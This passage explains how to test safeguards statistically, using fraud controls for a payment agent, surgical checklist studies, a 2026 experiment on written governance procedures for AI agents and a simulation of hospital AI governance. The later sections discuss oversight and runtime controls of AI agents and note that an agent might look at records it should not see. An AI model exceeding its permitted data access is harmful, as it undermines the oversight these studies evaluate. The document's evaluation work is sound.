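| List open | 10 | 5 |
| List locked | 4 | 3.5 |

Calls alone halve the incidents, and locking the list alone cuts them by 60 per cent. If each change had the same proportional effect whether or not the other was in place, the company would have 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 incidents per million with both. It has 3.5, and the size of this interaction is:

interaction ratio = (both × neither) ÷ (calls only × lock only) = (3.5 × 10) ÷ (5 × 4) = 1.75

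A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction, and a ratio above 1 means the two changes overlap, probably because both mainly stop forged updates to bank details. Once the list is locked, calls reduce incidents by only an eighth, so a company that has already locked its list may decide that the calls aren't worth the clerks' time. Two separate trials, each with the other safeguard left as it was, would not have shown this overlap.

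The design uses data efficiently because every payment helps to measure both changes. With similar numbers of incidents in each group, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either change's average effect, so the company would need about four times as many payments to measure the interaction as precisely.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

Many companies won't withhold a promising safeguard from randomly chosen offices, but few can introduce one everywhere on the same day. The offices still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group.

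Suppose the company's northern office starts the calls in April and the southern office doesn't. Fraud is rising in both places.

| | Incidents per million, January to March | Incidents per million, April to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (calls from April) | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| South (no calls yet) | 8 | 12 | +4 |

The northern office on its own would credit the calls with a fall of 25 per cent. The method called difference-in-differences also takes into account what happened in the south:

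effect = (change in the north) − (change in the south) = −2.5 − 4 = −6.5 incidents per million

This relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the calls, the northern rate would have risen by the same amount as the southern one. Under that assumption, the northern rate would have reached 14, and the calls reduced it to 7.5.

For safeguards, it often makes more sense to assume that the rates would have risen by the same proportion. The terms in the incident rate multiply, so 50 per cent more fraud means 50 per cent more incidents in every office. The northern rate would have risen to 15 without the calls, so the calls halved it. The two versions of the assumption can't both be true here because the offices started at different levels.

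Nobody can check directly what would have happened in the north. The company can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. A few things commonly break it:

- Managers may start the calls in the north because it has just had a terrible quarter. If that quarter was bad luck, the rate would have fallen anyway.
- Fraudsters who fail in the north may move to the south. The southern rate then rises because of the calls, and the calculation exaggerates their benefit.
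- The northern office may get a new version of the agent in the same month.

Adding offices one after another helps, because a coincidence would have to recur each time an office started making calls to be mistaken for an effect of the calls. The company can also draw lots for the order, so that managers can't put the worst offices first. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. It still needs careful analysis, because calls are more common later in the year, when fraud may also have changed for other reasons. If clerks get better at the calls with practice, comparing later offices with those already making them can understate the benefit.

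### How many payments a trial needs

Serious incidents are rare, so even a well-designed trial may have to be enormous. Let r1 and r2 be the incident rates without and with the change. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × (r1 + r2) ÷ (r1 − r2)²

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 reflects the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 the 80 per cent chance. For a fall from 10 to 5 incidents per million, n is 7.85 × 15 ÷ 25, or 4.7 million payments in each group and 9.4 million in total. The payments company handles that total in about eleven months. The wholesaler, with 120,000 payments a year, would need almost 80 years.

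Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 would take 35 million payments in each group. The formula also assumes that incidents happen independently. If successful frauds always came in batches of four, the company would need four times as many payments.

One way to make a trial smaller is to count something more common than incidents.

| What the company counts | Change to detect | Needed in each group |
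|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 to 5 per million | 4.7 million payments |
| Dangerous payments that get past runtime controls | 20 to 10 per million | 2.4 million payments |
| Dangerous payments that get past release review | 200 to 100 per million | 240,000 payments |
| Planted frauds that the clerks miss | 50% to 25% | 55 planted frauds |

For the planted frauds, r(1 − r) replaces each r in the formula's sum, because the rates are no longer tiny. With planted frauds, the wholesaler could finish a test in a few weeks that would take decades with real incidents.

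Measuring a more common event instead of harm requires the extra assumption that whatever reduces the event also reduces harm. Better runtime controls might cut the dangerous payments that reach the clerks from 20 to 10 per million by blocking only crude frauds that the clerks would have caught anyway. Near misses would then fall to zero, but incidents would stay at 10 per million. Using planted frauds has another weakness, since clerks may handle them differently from real ones.

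The number of near misses can also rise because clerks get better at their job and catch more frauds. This number can therefore help to judge a change to an earlier layer, but it would make an improvement in the clerks' own work look like a failure.

### The surgical checklist

Hospitals have already had a long dispute about whether a simple safeguard, the surgical checklist, works. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams used it to confirm aloud, for example, that they had the right patient and had given antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of the 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8 per cent of the 3,955 after, and major complications, including deaths, fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

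The researchers based the study's sample size on complications because they are more common than deaths. At the rates they found, detecting a 20 per cent fall in complications takes about 2,900 patients in each period, while detecting the same fall in deaths takes about 23,000. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only because it was so large.

The study had no comparison hospitals, because the researchers feared that staff would carry the checklist from one operating room to another. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of other trends. But along with the checklist, the hospitals received information about their weaknesses and introduced team briefings, and three of them changed where they gave antibiotics.

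The results at one hospital show how hard it is to name the cause. For 94 per cent of patients, its staff took all six safety measures that the researchers tracked, before and after they began using the checklist. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. Better performance of those six measures can't explain the fall, but the briefings might, as might chance or another change at the hospital.

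*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compares surgical outcomes before and after a whole province adopted checklists. Across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and complications barely changed. The plausible range for deaths ran from 20 per cent lower odds to 3 per cent higher, which rules out anything close to the halving reported in 2009 but leaves room for a modest benefit. Reliably detecting a fall that small would have taken about 295,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as the study had.

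The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison. Hospitals adopted the checklist at different times between June 2008 and September 2010, but the researchers compared each hospital with its own past rather than with hospitals that had not yet adopted it.

There are several explanations for the gap between the two results, and they don't all hold up equally well.

**Hospitals may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.** Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) casts doubt on such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in 39 per cent of operations.

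**Outpatient operations don't explain much of the gap between the Ontario and 2009 results.** In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach, Dimick and colleagues later debated the checklist's value. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who helped run the 2009 study, object that Ontario's figures include many minor outpatient operations and cover too short a period. But even among inpatients alone, deaths fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, a relative drop of 8 per cent.

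**The 2009 study may have overestimated the effect.** Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. Successful trials are also more likely to be published, and surgical deaths tend to decline over time anyway.

Looking only at patients whose teams completed the checklist doesn't isolate its effect. At the Dutch hospital, these patients had about a quarter of the odds of death that patients had before the checklist was introduced, but patients whose teams didn't use it at all had odds 57 per cent higher than before. Skipping the checklist is very unlikely to have caused that increase, because nobody had used it in the earlier period either. Teams were probably skipping it for patients who were already in greater danger, such as emergencies.

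A randomised design helps more. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in an order drawn by lot. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1 per cent, but that could have been chance.

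David Urbach and Justin Dimick fairly object that the 11.5 per cent leaves out patients whose teams didn't complete the checklist, but including them raises the rate only to about 12.4 per cent. The small number of specialties is a more serious problem. Orthopaedics supplied 33 per cent of the operations before the checklist and 55 per cent of those after it, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

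Studies with comparison groups disagree too. *A checklist-based intervention to improve surgical outcomes in Michigan* (Reames, Krell and Campbell, 2015) found no difference between hospitals that joined a checklist programme and hospitals that didn't. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths in Scotland fell by about 37 per cent, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. The Scottish checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so the comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from the effect of the rest of the programme.

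The combined evidence fits a modest benefit that depends on how hospitals introduce the checklist. It doesn't justify expecting deaths to halve wherever a government makes the checklist compulsory.

A before-and-after study can still be right. Infections fell sharply in more than 100 Michigan intensive care units during another safety programme, which had no comparison group. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that later controlled research, including a randomised trial elsewhere, suggested the effect was probably real.

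### An experiment on written rules for agents

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same task with and without a safeguard, which a hospital cannot do with a patient. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) used this kind of comparison to test whether a written procedure improves agents' work. The procedure was about 5,200 characters long and described how to carry out a task and which kinds of decision the agent must not make alone.

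The agents worked on up to 75 simulated health-administration tasks in three areas: requesting an insurer's approval for treatment (prior authorisation), reviewing such requests for the insurer (utilisation management), and coordinating patients' care (care management). A task counted as a success only if it passed every required check. The model, the tools and the AI judge stayed the same within each comparison.

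| Model and area | Successes without the procedure | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code, prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
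| Qwen3.6, first two areas combined | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The procedure helped several strong models with prior authorisation, but results in the other two areas were mixed. Opus 4.8 also succeeded at two more utilisation management tasks, while GPT-5.6-sol succeeded at four fewer care management tasks. Qwen3.6, a smaller model, had 4 successes in 20 with a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved, which was better than it did with the whole procedure. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure takes up limited capacity that a weaker model needs for the task, but they present this as a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways.

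Reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 tasks in each group if the groups contain different tasks. Running the same tasks under both conditions can reduce that number, but 20 is still far too few. Johnson and Naimi found that the result for the single sentence was not statistically significant. They also ran each task only once per condition, and when they repeated five borderline tasks, two of the results changed.

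Their two-by-two experiment shows why testing changes separately can be risky. It combined the procedure with a setting that made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reason for longer. In prior authorisation, each change raised the average score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two together raised it by 0.099, almost exactly the sum. In care management, the agent scored lower with both changes than with neither, and the number of tasks it finished fell from three or four in 25 to none.

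Another version gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a complete answer to each case should contain, based on the case's policy and published standards. This raised its success rate in prior authorisation to 68 per cent, but the researchers had refined the descriptions by studying failures on the same 25 tasks. With the case-specific facts removed, the rate was 48 per cent, still double the 24 per cent without any procedure.

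The experiment measured task success, so it can't show whether the procedure prevents incidents. An agent that fails to finish a form may harm nobody, and one that finishes it may have looked at records it shouldn't have seen. The procedure was just text in the agent's instructions. Johnson and Naimi did not test human approval, software-enforced rules, or a permanent log of evidence, all of which are part of their wider framework. Their results therefore provide little evidence about runtime controls or human oversight.

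### A simulation of hospital governance

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) reports a much more impressive figure, but from a computer simulation of three invented hospitals. Its governance framework, which includes a register of agents, enforced rules and automatic removal of old permissions, reduced simulated incidents by 56 to 63 per cent compared with no governance.

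Each month, the simulated agents had a chance of going wrong, for example by seeing more patient data than they needed. The researchers assumed that the full framework could detect between 78 and 92 per cent of such events, depending on the type, and would approach that level over six months. They assumed that hospitals without governance would detect none. A large fall in incidents follows almost directly from these assumptions.

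The researchers also checked the result with different settings. When they made events 50 per cent more likely and doubled the growth in the number of agents, the reduction was 56 per cent instead of 60. This small change offers limited reassurance, because more dangerous events raise the number of incidents with and without governance and so largely cancel out of the percentage, just as h cancels out of the trial of telephone calls. Changing how well the framework worked had a much larger effect. If its adoption stalled partway, the rate was 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111.

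Every comparison in the simulation was statistically significant, but researchers can make almost any simulated difference significant by running the program more times. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that there is no real data yet from hospitals using their framework, and they describe the results as projections.

The simulation is still useful for planning, for instance to estimate how much might be lost by introducing the framework slowly. To find out whether the framework works, a group of hospitals could introduce it one department at a time, in random order, and plant the same kinds of test event before and after each step. The share of those events that staff and software detected would replace the assumed 78 to 92 per cent. Departments probably detect some events without the framework, and tests in those still waiting for it would show how many.
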